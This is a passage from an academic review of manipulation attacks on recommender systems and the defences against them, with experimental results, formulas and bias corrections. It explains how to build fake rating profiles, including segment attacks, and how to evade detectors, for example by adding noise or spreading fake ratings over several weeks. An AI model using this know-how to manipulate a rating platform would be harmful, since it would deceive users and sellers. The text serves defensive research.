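| Segment | Favourites of one audience, with top ratings | Lowest ratings | What that audience likes |

Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, call the effort of gathering the information an attack needs the knowledge cost, and the effort of creating the accounts and ratings the execution cost. The random attack requires little knowledge, since anyone can estimate an overall average from a sample. The average attack uses each item's average rating, which many sites display. Mobasher and colleagues report that against a user-based system it works as well with a small subset of the catalogue as with all of it. The bandwagon attack needs only a best-seller list and no data from the site, because so many people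 have rated the best-sellers that a profile full of them overlaps with almost anyone's.

O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, also found that attacks could succeed when the attacker knew very little about the rating statistics their earlier attacks had relied on. Keeping the ratings secret is therefore a weak defence on its own. An operator has more options for making attacks harder to carry out, for instance by limiting how fast a new account can add ratings or by requiring a puzzle that is hard for programs to solve.

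### Lam and Riedl's experiments

*Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) contains the most detailed early measurements. Lam and Riedl worked in the University of Minnesota group that runs MovieLens, a film recommendation site, so they were studying attacks on their own system. They also had commercial abuse in mind. Sony Pictures had admitted in 2001 to advertising films with quotes from invented critics, and Amazon had already had trouble with its recommendations.

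Their dataset held 999,799 ratings, on a scale of one to five, by 7,463 users on 3,404 films. They picked 22 target films, from an unreleased one with no ratings to one with 2,654, and ran 24 experiments, one for each combination of

- two algorithms, user-based and item-based;
- two kinds of fake profile, random and average;
- two goals, promotion and demotion;
- three attack sizes: 25, 50 or 100 fake users.

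The user-based algorithm is the neighbour method with the formula above, using the 20 most similar users who have rated the film. The item-based algorithm compares films instead of people. To predict Alice's rating of a film, it finds the 20 films she has rated that are most similar to it, meaning that other users tend to rate them alike, and averages her own ratings of those:

$$\hat r_{ui}=\frac{\sum_{j} s_{ij}\,r_{uj}}{\sum_{j}|s_{ij}|}$$

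The similarity between films i and j is $s_{ij}$. A fake user's rating can affect the average only by changing which films the system treats as similar.

Lam and Riedl had each fake user rate every film in the catalogue, because good nearest-neighbour systems discount similarity between users who have few films in common, so a short profile would have little influence. A hundred fake users are only 1.3% of all users, but they add about 340,000 ratings, a third as many as the real users had supplied. Lam and Riedl concede that an operator could catch these accounts just by looking for users with absurdly many ratings. They weren't trying to hide the attack, and they reasoned that if the usual accuracy measures missed even such a crude one, operators had cause to worry.

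Lam and Riedl measured success in two ways. Prediction shift is the average change in the predicted rating of the target films, counted here as positive when it moves the way the attacker wants. But users mostly see a list of recommendations, and raising a film from two stars to three will not put it on the list, while raising it from four to five may. So they also counted how many target films a user could expect to find in the top N recommendations. Tied films each count as a proportional share of the places they tie for. If one target film is second in a list of five, and another ties with two ordinary films for the last two places, the count is 1 + 2/3. They set N to 40 after examining 137,991 searches on MovieLens, half of which ended within the first 40 films.

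The table gives their results for 100 fake users. The last column shows the rise in the system's mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and real ratings.

| Algorithm | Goal | Profiles | Prediction shift | Change in top-40 places | Rise in overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Promotion | Random | 0.830 | +1,649% | 0.009 |
| User-based | Promotion | Average | 1.300 | +1,918% | 0.019 |
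| User-based | Demotion | Random | 0.759 | −32% | 0.010 |
| User-based | Demotion | Average | 0.956 | −75% | 0.023 |
| Item-based | Promotion | Random | 0.069 | +229% | 0.004 |
| Item-based | Promotion | Average | 0.471 | +117% | 0.010 |
| Item-based | Demotion | Random | −0.092 | +333% | 0.004 |
| Item-based | Demotion | Average | 0.361 | −71% | 0.014 |

Before any attack, the user-based system put an average of 0.57 target films in each user's top 40. The attack raised that by 1,918%, to about 11.5, more than half of the 22 target films. With only 25 average profiles, the rise was already 1,286%. Under the same attack with 100 profiles, the item-based system's figure rose from 0.24 to about 0.52, a change a seller would hardly notice. Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer the item-based method.

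The random profiles worked better than one might expect against the user-based system. Their ratings agree with a given viewer's only by chance, but among 100 fake profiles some will agree slightly, and the system accepted any neighbour with a similarity of at least 0.1. Lam and Riedl also tested whether a neighbourhood of 20 was too small to withstand fake profiles. When they repeated some experiments with 500 neighbours, the system was slightly easier to attack.

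The two measures of success, prediction shift and places gained in the top 40, sometimes disagree, so ranking attacks by prediction shift alone can put them in the wrong order. Against the item-based system, random promotion profiles barely moved the predictions but tripled the number of places in the top 40. Average profiles moved the predictions far more but gained fewer places, and adding more of them reduced the gain, from 158% with 25 profiles to 117% with 100.

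The random demotion attack on the item-based system had the opposite of its intended effect. The fake users gave the target films one star, but the films' appearances in the top 40 rose by 146% with 25 fake users and 333% with 100. Their predicted ratings also rose slightly. Lam and Riedl did not know why, but they had seen small examples in which pushing an item down for one user pushed it up for another, and suspected something similar here. The item-based formula makes the reversal a little less surprising but doesn't explain it. A fake user's one-star rating changes the similarities between films, and whether that lowers or raises a prediction depends on how each real user rated the films that now count as similar.

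### Why the overall error hardly moved

Lam and Riedl had expected that an operator watching the system's overall accuracy would not notice an attack. The largest rise in the mean absolute error was 0.023 of a star, and a calculation from their data shows why it was so small. The 22 target films had 10,010 real ratings between them, 1% of the total. Even if an attack made the prediction for each of those ratings a full star worse, the overall error would rise by only 0.01. The rest of the 0.023 rise must come from side effects on other films. An unreleased film has no real ratings to compare with the predictions, so falsely promoting it cannot raise the error through its own predictions.

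Still, they judged the evidence insufficient to settle the matter. Although small, a change of 0.02 was about the size of improvements that researchers had published as significant advances, so an operator with a very steady baseline might notice the larger attacks. They advised operators to watch such measures but still worry about attacks. Users are even less likely to notice, since MovieLens showed predictions only to the nearest half star. Some evidence also suggests that users would make the damage worse. Lam and Riedl cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw a manipulated prediction tended to rate the film closer to it, so honest users' ratings would add to the distortion.

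Under the user-based algorithm, films with the fewest ratings were the easiest to promote. With 100 average profiles, the number of ratings a film already had accounted for most of the variation in how many top-40 places it gained (r² = 0.874). The algorithm draws neighbours only from users who have rated the film, so if 17 real users have rated it, 100 fake profiles can take up nearly the whole neighbourhood. New releases have few ratings and are what sellers most want to promote. Lam and Riedl suggested that operators get the first ratings of a new item from professional critics or trusted volunteers.

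A long-time MovieLens user was convinced that this was already happening to new films, which partly prompted the study. Lam and Riedl searched the real ratings for signs of it and found none.

### The segment attack on item-based systems

The advice to prefer item-based systems did not last long. In early 2005, Burke and colleagues explained why the existing attacks failed against these systems. An attacker can write an entire user profile, but an item's profile consists of everyone's ratings of it, and the attacker can only add to those. The average attack also fails because it gives each film its usual rating, which provides almost no information about which films are similar.

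The effect is visible in the usual measure of similarity between films, the adjusted cosine:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{\sum_u (r_{ui}-\bar r_u)(r_{uj}-\bar r_u)}{\sqrt{\sum_u (r_{ui}-\bar r_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_u (r_{uj}-\bar r_u)^2}}$$

A user makes two films more similar by rating both well above that user's own average. A fake profile of 100 films in the style of the average attack might give five stars to the target, 3.9 to *Alien* and about 3.6 to the rest. Its average is about 3.6, and it adds about 0.4 to the numerator of the similarity formula for the target and *Alien*. If the profile instead gives five stars to the target, *Alien* and two other horror films, and one star to the other 96, its average falls to 1.16. The target and *Alien* are then each 3.84 above the average, and the profile adds 14.7 to the numerator. It also makes the target slightly less similar to the 96 films with one star.

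In a toy example with seven real users, Burke and colleagues used five profiles built on this principle to raise the similarity between Eve's book and Alice's favourite from −0.78 to 0.77. But Eve had to know what Alice liked, and would need new profiles for every other reader. Mobasher and colleagues made the idea practical by targeting a group of users with similar tastes. An attacker can guess what horror fans like without access to a database, and the maker of a horror film would rather reach them than other viewers. Once the fake profiles make the new film appear similar to *Alien* and *Psycho*, the item-based formula predicts a high rating for people who rated those films highly and a low one for people who didn't.

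They tested the attack on a smaller MovieLens dataset of 100,000 ratings by 943 users on 1,682 films. They targeted users who had given four or five stars to three of five horror films: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. They promoted 50 different films in turn and averaged the results. Among the horror fans, the segment attack moved the item-based predictions more than the average attack did, although it needs much less knowledge. Its effect on all users was smaller. The effect on the target audience grew when they defined that audience more narrowly, but it was already strong among users who liked two of the five films. A second audience, built around Harrison Ford's films, gave similar results.

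Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues (2006) measured the segment attack's effect on an item-based system in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*. Fake profiles equal to 1% of the users, about ten accounts, raised the system's predictions for the horror fans by 0.6 stars. The average rating in this dataset is 3.6, so a rise of 1.4 would lift an average film to the top of the scale. The same attack moved the user-based system's predictions further, so the item-based method keeps some of its advantage.

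These figures show the attack at its most effective, because Williams and colleagues chose the number of filler items that produced the largest shift for each attack and algorithm. In simulations with 943 users, 1% is about ten accounts, which anyone could create, but on a service with ten million users it is 100,000. An attacker there might need far fewer than 1%, especially for an item that few people have rated, but simulations this small can't show how the number of accounts needed grows with the size of the service.

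By 2007 the same group no longer presented the item-based method as a safer alternative. In *Toward trustworthy recommender systems*, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2007) concluded from more extensive simulations that user-based and item-based algorithms are both highly vulnerable to particular attacks. They saw more promise in hybrid systems, which combine ratings with other information such as item descriptions, and in programs that detect fake profiles. An attacker who has only fake accounts can make a cookery book look popular with horror fans but can't change its description, although sellers often write the descriptions of their own items.

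## The first detectors and manipulation-resistant algorithms, 2005–2010

An operator can find and delete fake profiles, or choose an algorithm whose recommendations fake profiles can't change much. Researchers worked on both approaches in the second half of the 2000s. The known attacks generated profiles by a few standard methods, such as the average and segment attacks, and the early detectors looked for traces of those methods.

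### Features that give a fake profile away

Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir proposed some of the first measurements for this purpose in 2005. One of them, rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA), measures how far a user's ratings lie from everyone else's:

$$\mathrm{RDMA}_u=\frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{i}\frac{|r_{ui}-\bar r_i|}{c_i}$$

Here $n_u$ is the number of items user u has rated, $\bar r_i$ is the average rating of item i, and $c_i$ is the number of ratings it has received. Dividing by $c_i$ gives the most weight to disagreements about rarely rated items, which are the easiest to promote.

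Suppose a new film has ten ratings that average two stars. A single fake profile gives it five stars and also rates 100 popular films, each with 1,000 ratings, about one star away from their averages. The fake profile's RDMA is 0.0034, while a real user who rates the popular films in the same way and skips the new one scores 0.001. But if 50 fake profiles do this, the new film has 60 ratings and an average of 4.5, and each fake profile scores about the same as the real user. The larger attack is harder to detect with RDMA because the fake ratings have moved the average that the formula compares them with.

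Another feature, the degree of similarity with top neighbours, works better against large attacks. It is a user's average similarity to the few users most like them. Fake profiles generated the same way tend to be each other's nearest neighbours, so their scores rise as more are added.

Williams, in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems* (2006), combined features of this kind in a classifier trained on profiles labelled real or fake. Such a classifier recognises only attacks that resemble its training examples, but Williams argued that this might be enough. The known attacks work well because researchers designed them by reverse engineering the recommender, so an attacker who departs from them to escape detection will probably get less effect from each profile and need more profiles. A large attack is easier to notice by other means, such as a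 sudden change in an item's ratings.

### Precision, recall and the size of the attack

Researchers judge a detector by its recall, the share of fake profiles it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged profiles that are fake. Precision depends heavily on the size of the attack. The table shows this for a hypothetical detector with 95% recall on a dataset of 943 real users, the size of the smaller MovieLens set.

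| Fake profiles | Recall | Precision if it flags 5% of real users | Precision if it flags 1% of real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 17% | 50% |
| 50 | 95% | 50% | 83% |
| 100 | 95% | 67% | 91% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but when there are ten fakes, most of the accounts it flags may belong to real people. On a service with ten million users, wrongly flagging 1% would affect 100,000 accounts. Many of these would belong to people with unusual tastes, and Williams points out that serving such people is one of the main strengths of collaborative filtering.

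Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, criticized existing detectors for having low precision and needing a lot of training data. Mehta proposed two methods that need no labelled examples. One sorts users into overlapping groups and searches those groups for fake users. The other uses principal component analysis, the technique behind the network detector that Rubinstein and colleagues poisoned.

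### Why near-identical profiles stand out

Mehta treated each user as a variable in a principal component analysis, which finds groups of users whose ratings vary together. A user's coefficient in each component shows how strongly that user takes part in the pattern.

Suppose 900 real users all have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, because most people prefer good films to bad ones. Fifty fakes made from one recipe have a correlation of 0.9 with one another and zero with the real users. In the leading component, the real users all have equal coefficients and the fakes have coefficients of zero. In the next component, only the fakes have nonzero coefficients. An eccentric real user would have coefficients near zero in both. If users are plotted by their two coefficients, the fakes form a group apart from everyone else, so a program can find them without having seen an attack before.

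Mehta reported high accuracy for both methods in experiments, and *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering* (Mehta and Nejdl, 2009) again used the similarity among fake profiles to find them. A practical drawback of the principal-component method is that the operator has to specify how many profiles to flag. If the operator chooses 50, precision can't exceed 20% when there are 10 fakes, and recall can't exceed 50% when there are 100.

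### Altered attacks

An attacker who knows about these detectors can alter the fake profiles to evade them. Williams considered three ways to do this: adding random noise to the ratings, shifting some of a profile's ratings up or down so that the fakes look less alike, and giving the target slightly less than the top rating.

By Williams's argument, such disguises should weaken an attack, and sometimes they do. In a neighbour-based system that subtracts each user's average, a fake profile with an average rating of 3.6 pushes the target up by 1.4 stars if it rates the target five, but by only 0.4 if it rates it four. Profiles in a segment attack average about 1.2 stars, so lowering the target's rating from five to four reduces the push by only about a quarter.

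An operator who monitors items instead of users doesn't need to recognise an attack recipe, but an attacker can evade this check by adding fake ratings slowly. Suppose a film normally receives 30 ratings a week with an average of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1, and the operator investigates any week whose average is more than three standard errors too high. Twenty fake five-star ratings in one week raise the average to 4.16, above the limit of 4.07. Spread evenly over ten weeks, they raise each week's average to only about 3.69, while the limit for a week with 32 ratings is 4.18.

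Two papers in the privacy and security session of the 2009 ACM Conference on Recommender Systems (RecSys) made the problem more general. Cheng and Hurley designed an attack on recommenders that group similar profiles together. Its fake profiles have little in common with one another, and the attacker can easily hide them from the principal-component detector while keeping the attack effective. In the example above, a fake with a correlation of 0.1 with both real users and other fakes gets exactly the same coefficient as everyone else.

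In the other paper, Hurley, Cheng and Zhang showed that an attacker can create effective profiles that evade all the detection strategies proposed up to then, but that a carefully designed statistical detector could catch them. They left open whether an attacker could make effective profiles that are also statistically identical to real ones. If so, no detector that examines profiles alone could tell the fake profiles from real ones, and the operator would need an algorithm that limits their effect without identifying them.

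### Linear algorithms

Van Roy and Yan (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved such a limit for algorithms that predict probabilities. Their algorithms estimate how likely a user is to give each possible set of ratings. Van Roy and Yan call an algorithm linear if combining two datasets simply mixes the estimates it would have made from each of them:

$$P(\cdot\mid Y,Z)=(1-r)\,P(\cdot\mid Y)+r\,P(\cdot\mid Z)$$

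Y stands for the honest profiles, Z for the manipulators' profiles, and r for the manipulators' share of the total. The algorithm's input doesn't mark which profiles are honest.

The algorithm gives less weight to the fake data as they lead to mistakes. Suppose r is 0.1, so that the manipulated data start with 10% of the weight, and users rate items simply as good or bad. For each item, the honest data give an 80% chance to the rating a particular user is most likely to give, while the manipulated data give it 50%. The odds in favour of the manipulated data are multiplied by 0.5/0.8 each time the user gives that rating, and by 0.5/0.2 each time the user gives the other. After ten ratings, eight of them as the honest data predicted, the weight on the manipulated data has fallen to 1.6%, and after twenty in the same proportion it is 0.2%.

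If the manipulated data predict the user's ratings just as well as the honest data do, their weight doesn't fall, but they aren't distorting those predictions either. This gives Van Roy and Yan their bound:

$$\text{distortion}\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

Here n is the number of ratings the user has given. Distortion is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the fakes, averaged over those n ratings. For each rating, the divergence is the expected logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the honest data to its probability under the combined data. The bound follows from the definition of linear. The mixture gives any sequence of ratings at least 1 − r times its probability under the honest data, so the logarithm for the whole sequence can't exceed ln(1/(1 − r)). The divergences for the single ratings add up to the expected value of that logarithm,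 so their average is at most ln(1/(1 − r))/n.

The proof holds whatever the fake profiles contain, even if the manipulators coordinate and know both the algorithm and all the honest ratings.

With r = 0.10 and n = 21, the bound is 0.105/21, or about 0.005. Van Roy and Yan show that when ratings are either good or bad, the share of correct predictions falls by at most the square root of half the divergence. Here that is the square root of 0.0025, or 0.05, so a system that would be right 80% of the time is still right at least about 75% of the time. The table gives the largest possible loss, in percentage points, for other cases.

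| Ratings the user has given | 1% of profiles fake | 10% fake | 50% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 23 | 59 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 10 | 26 |
| 21 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 13 |
| 40 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 9.3 |

New users get little protection from manipulation. Van Roy and Yan suggest that a service could ask for a set number of ratings before it recommends anything, though this would test the patience of new users, whom the service most wants to keep.

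### How nearest-neighbour methods fail to learn

A nearest-neighbour method has no comparable guarantee, because a wrong prediction doesn't necessarily reduce the weight it gives the responsible profiles. Van Roy and Yan construct a case in which the method never improves.

All honest users agree that odd-numbered products are good and even-numbered ones bad. Products come in pairs (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on), and each honest user rates both products in a pair or neither. Every possible pattern of rated and unrated pairs occurs once among the honest users. For each honest profile, the manipulators add a copy that keeps its ratings but fills every blank pair by rating the odd-numbered product bad and the even-numbered one good.

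A new user now rates the products in order, and the method predicts the rating of product 101 from the profiles that agree best with the first 100 ratings. It can use only profiles that include a rating for product 101, which leaves equal numbers of honest profiles, their copies, and fakes whose honest originals left the pair blank. The product is rated good in the honest profiles and their copies but bad in the fakes, so the prediction is 2/3 when it should be 1. The same error occurs for products 3 and 1,001. In each case, the honest users who could have outvoted the fakes did not rate the product.

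### What the average conceals

Van Roy and Yan state that their bound gives no guarantee for any single product. Fake profiles can behave like ordinary users on everything except one target, so their weight does not fall until the user rates the target. All the distortion the bound permits can then fall on that one prediction. The bound is also an average over users, so it does not rule out something like the segment attack. Suppose 2% of honest users are horror fans, and fakes that imitate them perfectly make up 1% of all profiles. For a horror fan, the fakes carry about a third of the weight, however many films the fan has rated. If the honest data give the target a 20% chance of pleasing this fan, the combined data give it 47%. Later researchers combined the votes of many small models and proved limits for individual users' recommendations.

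Van Roy and Yan tested their theory on a sample of Netflix data with 5,000 users, 500 films and about 200,000 ratings. They trained three algorithms on 4,000 of the users and predicted the ratings of the other 1,000. Then they added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake profiles, so that fakes made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the training profiles. The fakes all gave the top rating to the same 250 films and imitated ordinary ratings for the rest.

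One of the algorithms, kernel density estimation, is exactly linear. It weights every stored profile by how well that profile fits the ratings the user has given so far. Another, naive Bayes, assumes that users belong to a number of types and becomes approximately linear as the data grow. Both stayed below the bound throughout. The third, a nearest-neighbour method with ten neighbours, exceeded it by a wide margin. It was also the least accurate of the three on clean data for users with long histories, so robustness did not require giving up accuracy here. None of the three was competitive with Netflix's own system. Van Roy and Yan attribute this to not having tuned the algorithms for accuracy.

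A measure that averages over films suits an attack that promotes half the catalogue, but an attack on a single film would barely change the average, as with the overall error in Lam and Riedl's experiments. Van Roy and Yan's theory and Cheng and Hurley's attack may therefore both be right, because a system can keep its average distortion low and still be manipulated on one target. Van Roy and Yan thought that several of the model-based systems that had resisted earlier attacks were approximately linear. Cheng and Hurley thought those systems looked robust because nobody had yet designed an attack for them.

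### Making accounts earn their influence

The influence limiter, which Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007, uses the order in which ratings arrive, unlike the other methods. Their *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) compares it to a prediction market, where traders gain or lose according to how their trades move the price. For one user, say Alice, the limiter works as follows.

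1. When another account rates an item, the system records how much that rating changes Alice's prediction.
2. If Alice later rates the item herself, the system checks whether the change brought the prediction closer to her rating or moved it further away.
3. It adds the improvement to the account's record, or subtracts the damage.
4. It limits the account's effect on the next item, so that the most harm it could do is no greater than its net record of help plus a small starting allowance.

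The operator chooses the total damage c to tolerate and the number n of fake accounts to withstand, and each account starts with an allowance of c/n. An attacker with n accounts can therefore do at most c of net damage, even if there are hardly any honest raters. An account can gain more influence only by improving Alice's predictions.

The guarantee concerns net damage, and an attacker may not value all items equally. A seller could give honest ratings to fifty films it has no stake in, then use the influence gained to promote the one film it wants to sell. Resnick and Sami consider this acceptable because the recommender has gained as much as it loses, but the seller may still benefit. They also measure only the immediate effect of each rating, while an attacker might enter a rating to change later predictions. Resnick and Sami describe this threat as more acute for recommenders than for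 markets because the algorithms are well known.

The protection also discards information from honest users, because the system can't tell a new honest account from a new fake one and has to ignore most of what both contribute. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most with the logarithm of n/c. The growth is logarithmic because an account with little influence can do only a little good, so its influence grows in proportion to its current level. If each helpful rating raised an account's influence by 10%, it would take 73 ratings to grow from a thousandth of full influence to all of it, and 145 to grow from a millionth. Protection against a thousand times as many fakes would only double the number of ratings needed, but on a site where most people rate twenty films, most would never reach full influence in either case.

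They also prove that any method with the same guarantee must lose information at this rate in the worst case. The proof uses fake accounts that rate at random. Until an account has rated many items, it is hard to tell a well-informed rater from a lucky guesser, so the system must limit the influence of both. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a system with this guarantee has to discard everything its honest users contribute. The operator therefore has to find another way to limit how many accounts an attacker can create. Van Roy and Yan mention asking for a credit card number, which might work in a shop but would intrude on privacy and drive people away from a site like YouTube.

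## Ratings that are missing, biased or wrong without an attacker, 2007–2020

Honest ratings can misrepresent what people like, because people choose what to rate, services choose what to show them, and the same person may rate the same film differently on another day. The detectors and influence limits of the 2000s treated honest ratings as accurate and looked for accounts that distorted the record. Operators can correct for some of the distortion in honest ratings, but one common correction can also give a fake rating more weight.

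### Songs people chose and songs they were given

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, which first appeared in 2007, compared people's ratings of songs they chose to rate with their ratings of songs picked at random. They used LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service, whose listeners rated songs from one to five to influence what it played. Over three weeks in 2006, 35,786 listeners each answered a questionnaire and then rated ten songs drawn at random from a fixed set of 1,000, with a thirty-second clip of each. They compared these ratings with the ones listeners had already given to songs from the same set in normal use. Most of the analysis used only the 5,400 participants with at least ten such earlier ratings.

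Four-star and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs. In about 1,700 cases, a listener happened to draw a song they had rated before, and the old and new ratings agreed well, so the gap was not caused by people answering differently in a study.

The questionnaire asked listeners how often they rated a song they heard, depending on what they thought of it.

| Opinion of the song | Listeners who said they rate such songs "very often" |
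|---|---|
| Hate | 77.6% |
| Don't like | 64.2% |
| Neutral | 36.5% |
| Like | 72.6% |
| Love | 93.9% |

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in the later *Recommender Systems: Missing Data and Statistical Model Estimation*, attribute the dip in the middle of the rating scale to how LaunchCast worked. Listeners could influence the choice of songs only by rating them, so they had a reason to rate songs they hated, to hear less of them, but little reason to rate songs they felt neutral about. They expect the pattern to differ on services that give people other reasons to rate.

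Marlin and colleagues also used both sets of ratings from 400 participants to estimate the propensity for each star value, which is the chance that LaunchCast had such a rating on record. The estimates were 0.014 for one star, 0.011 for two, 0.027 for three, 0.063 for four and 0.225 for five. A five-star opinion was 16 times as likely to be on record as a one-star opinion.

This seems to contradict the questionnaire, in which people said they rated hated songs more often than neutral ones. The results probably differ because the question was about songs people had heard, while the estimates cover all 1,000 songs. A station that adapts to its listener seldom plays songs the listener would hate, so few of those songs get rated.

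Marlin and colleagues concede that the gap between the two sets of ratings doesn't by itself prove that ratings are missing not at random, since a richer model might explain the gap using information the service had recorded, but they find the evidence compelling when combined with the questionnaire. The exact figures may not hold for other services, because the participants were volunteers and every song already had at least 500 ratings.

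### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

The 2011 account uses an extreme case to show what can go wrong when researchers test a recommender on ratings held out from the same dataset. Suppose a service records only five-star ratings. A model trained on this data will predict five stars for everything, and the test will find no errors, even if users would give one star to every item they haven't rated. Real data can come close to this, as about 90% of YouTube ratings at the time were five stars. Marlin (2009), in the slides for *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, describes the biases in training and testing as cancelling out.

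For a better test, Marlin and colleagues trained models on the songs listeners had chosen to rate and tested them on the random ones. The models clustered listeners with similar tastes and predicted ratings from the group. A model that ignored the reasons for missing ratings had a mean absolute error of 1.21 stars at best. Adding the five propensities above cut this to 0.71. With more groups, the first model fit the training data better but predicted ratings for the random songs slightly less accurately.

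The improvement depended on estimating the propensities from some random ratings. When the model learned the propensities itself, even with strong hints about their values, it did better than the model that left them out but fell well short of 0.71. It tended to infer that nearly all the missing ratings were twos.

The paper that accompanies the slides (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) added matrix factorisation and a nearest-neighbour method to the comparison, and tested every model on both random songs and songs that listeners had chosen. The two models that allowed for missing ratings predicted ratings best on the random songs, but the plain clustering model beat them both on the chosen songs. An operator who ran only the usual test, on chosen songs, would have picked the plain model, even though a recommender has to find good songs among those the listener has not rated.

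### Selection, exposure and popularity bias

Researchers don't always use the names for these distortions consistently. Selection bias, in the broad sense, means the recorded ratings are not a representative sample of all the ratings people would give. Some writers limit the term to the effect of users' own choices and call the effect of what the service shows them exposure bias. Positivity bias means people more often rate what they like. Popularity bias means popular items gather a disproportionate share of the data, both because more people seek them out and because recommenders show them more often than their popularity warrants. Users may also withhold ratings deliberately to influence the system.

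The data alone may not reveal which bias produced the ratings, so an operator could guess wrong and apply the wrong correction. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias*, point out that if people rate only what they love, and only a few songs are widely loved, those songs will collect most of the ratings, which looks like popularity bias but results from positivity bias. Conversely, if popular songs happen to be better than average, popularity bias will produce too many high ratings, as positivity bias would.

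An attacker can also exploit popularity bias. *PipAttack* (2021) targets recommenders that represent each item as a vector, as matrix factorisation does, and learn from updates computed on users' devices. These systems recommend popular items widely, and popular items tend to have similar vectors. The attacker uses public signs of popularity to learn what those vectors look like, then sends updates that make the target item's vector resemble them.

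### Inverse propensity scoring

The best-known correction is an old one in statistics. If young people answer a survey half as often as everyone else, the pollster counts each young person's answer twice. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied this to ratings. They compare recommending a film to giving a patient a drug, because in both cases the outcome is known only for the people who received it. Their estimate of a recommender's average error is

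$$\hat R_{\mathrm{IPS}}=\frac{1}{U\cdot I}\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{observed}}\frac{\delta_{ui}}{P_{ui}}$$

Here U is the number of users, I the number of items, $\delta_{ui}$ the error in the prediction for user u and item i, and $P_{ui}$ the propensity of that rating. The method is called inverse propensity scoring (IPS) because it divides by $P_{ui}$. A rating with a propensity of 0.05 appears in the data one time in twenty and counts twenty times when it does, so on average it counts once. This works only if every rating has some chance of being observed.

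The same formula estimates an average rating if the rating itself takes the place of the error. Suppose a listener would give five stars to 20 songs and two stars to 80, for a true average of 2.6. If the fives have a propensity of 0.5 and the twos 0.05, the service can expect to record ten fives and four twos, which average 4.14. With weighting, each five counts twice and each two counts twenty times:

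$$\frac{10\times 5/0.5+4\times 2/0.05}{100}=\frac{100+160}{100}=2.6$$

The correction is exact only on average. If the data happen to include two 2-star ratings instead of four, the estimate falls to 1.8, and if they include six, it rises to 3.4. The estimate's standard deviation in this example is about 0.8 stars, nearly all of it from the few ratings with large weights.

To train a recommender this way, Schnabel and colleagues divide each squared error in the matrix factorisation objective by the rating's propensity and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

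### How much the weighting helped

Schnabel and colleagues first tested their estimate on data where they knew the right answer. They took a MovieLens dataset, filled in the missing ratings by matrix factorisation and adjusted the completed table to a realistic mix of ratings. They then revealed 5% of the table. A rating of 4 or 5 was four times as likely to be revealed as a 3, 16 times as likely as a 2 and 64 times as likely as a 1.

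They used the revealed ratings to judge sets of predictions with known faults. One set was perfect except that it gave five stars to some films that users would rate one. Another gave five stars to the same number of films that users would rate four. The first set was worse, with a true mean absolute error of 0.102 against 0.026. The ordinary average over revealed ratings reversed the order, giving 0.011 and 0.173, because one-star ratings were rarely revealed. The weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

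They then trained recommenders on two real datasets that included ratings of randomly chosen items for testing. One was the Yahoo! song data. For the other, 290 online workers looked for a coat in a mock shop with 300 coats, then each rated 24 they had looked at and 16 picked at random.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary matrix factorisation | Weighted by propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | Mean absolute error | 1.154 | 0.810 |
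| Songs | Mean squared error | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Coats | Mean absolute error | 0.920 | 0.860 |
| Coats | Mean squared error | 1.202 | 1.093 |

Weighting nearly halved the squared error for songs but reduced it by only 9% for coats. This may be partly because the propensities for songs came from a sample of random ratings, while those for coats came only from facts about the shoppers and the coats.

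### Where the propensities come from

An operator knows the exact propensities only if the service itself chooses at random what to show. Otherwise the operator has to estimate them, which is the main objection to the method. In the example above, an operator who thought the twos had a propensity of 0.1 instead of 0.05 would give them half the weight they need and estimate the average at 1.8.

If the propensity depends only on the rating's value, the operator can calculate it by Bayes' rule:

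$$P(\text{observed}\mid r)=\frac{P(r\mid\text{observed})\,P(\text{observed})}{P(r)}$$

In the example, 14% of all ratings are recorded, ten fourteenths of those are fives, and 20% of all ratings, recorded or not, are fives, so the propensity of a five is (10/14 × 0.14)/0.20, or 0.5. The service can count the first two quantities, but to estimate the third it has to ask people to rate random items. If the propensity depends only on the item, the service doesn't need this sample and can use the number of ratings each item has received.

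Schnabel and colleagues found in simulations that weighting never did worse than the ordinary average, even when they estimated the propensities from very few random ratings. But in those simulations the propensity depended only on the rating's value, as their estimator assumed, so they did not test how weighting performs when that assumption is false.

Huang and colleagues tested the assumption in simulations and found that a correction based on one factor, either the item or the rating value, worked only when that factor dominated the bias. They proposed estimating a propensity for every combination of item and rating value, which takes far more data. The 1,000 Yahoo! songs have 5,000 such combinations, but the random sample that Schnabel and colleagues set aside to estimate propensities held only about 2,700 ratings. Huang and colleagues therefore smoothed the estimates and changed the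 training procedure to make it more stable. With these changes, their method was more accurate and more reliable than single-factor corrections on both real and simulated data.

Clipping, a common way to limit the effect of very small propensities, raises every propensity below a chosen minimum to that minimum. This makes the estimate less variable but brings back some of the bias.

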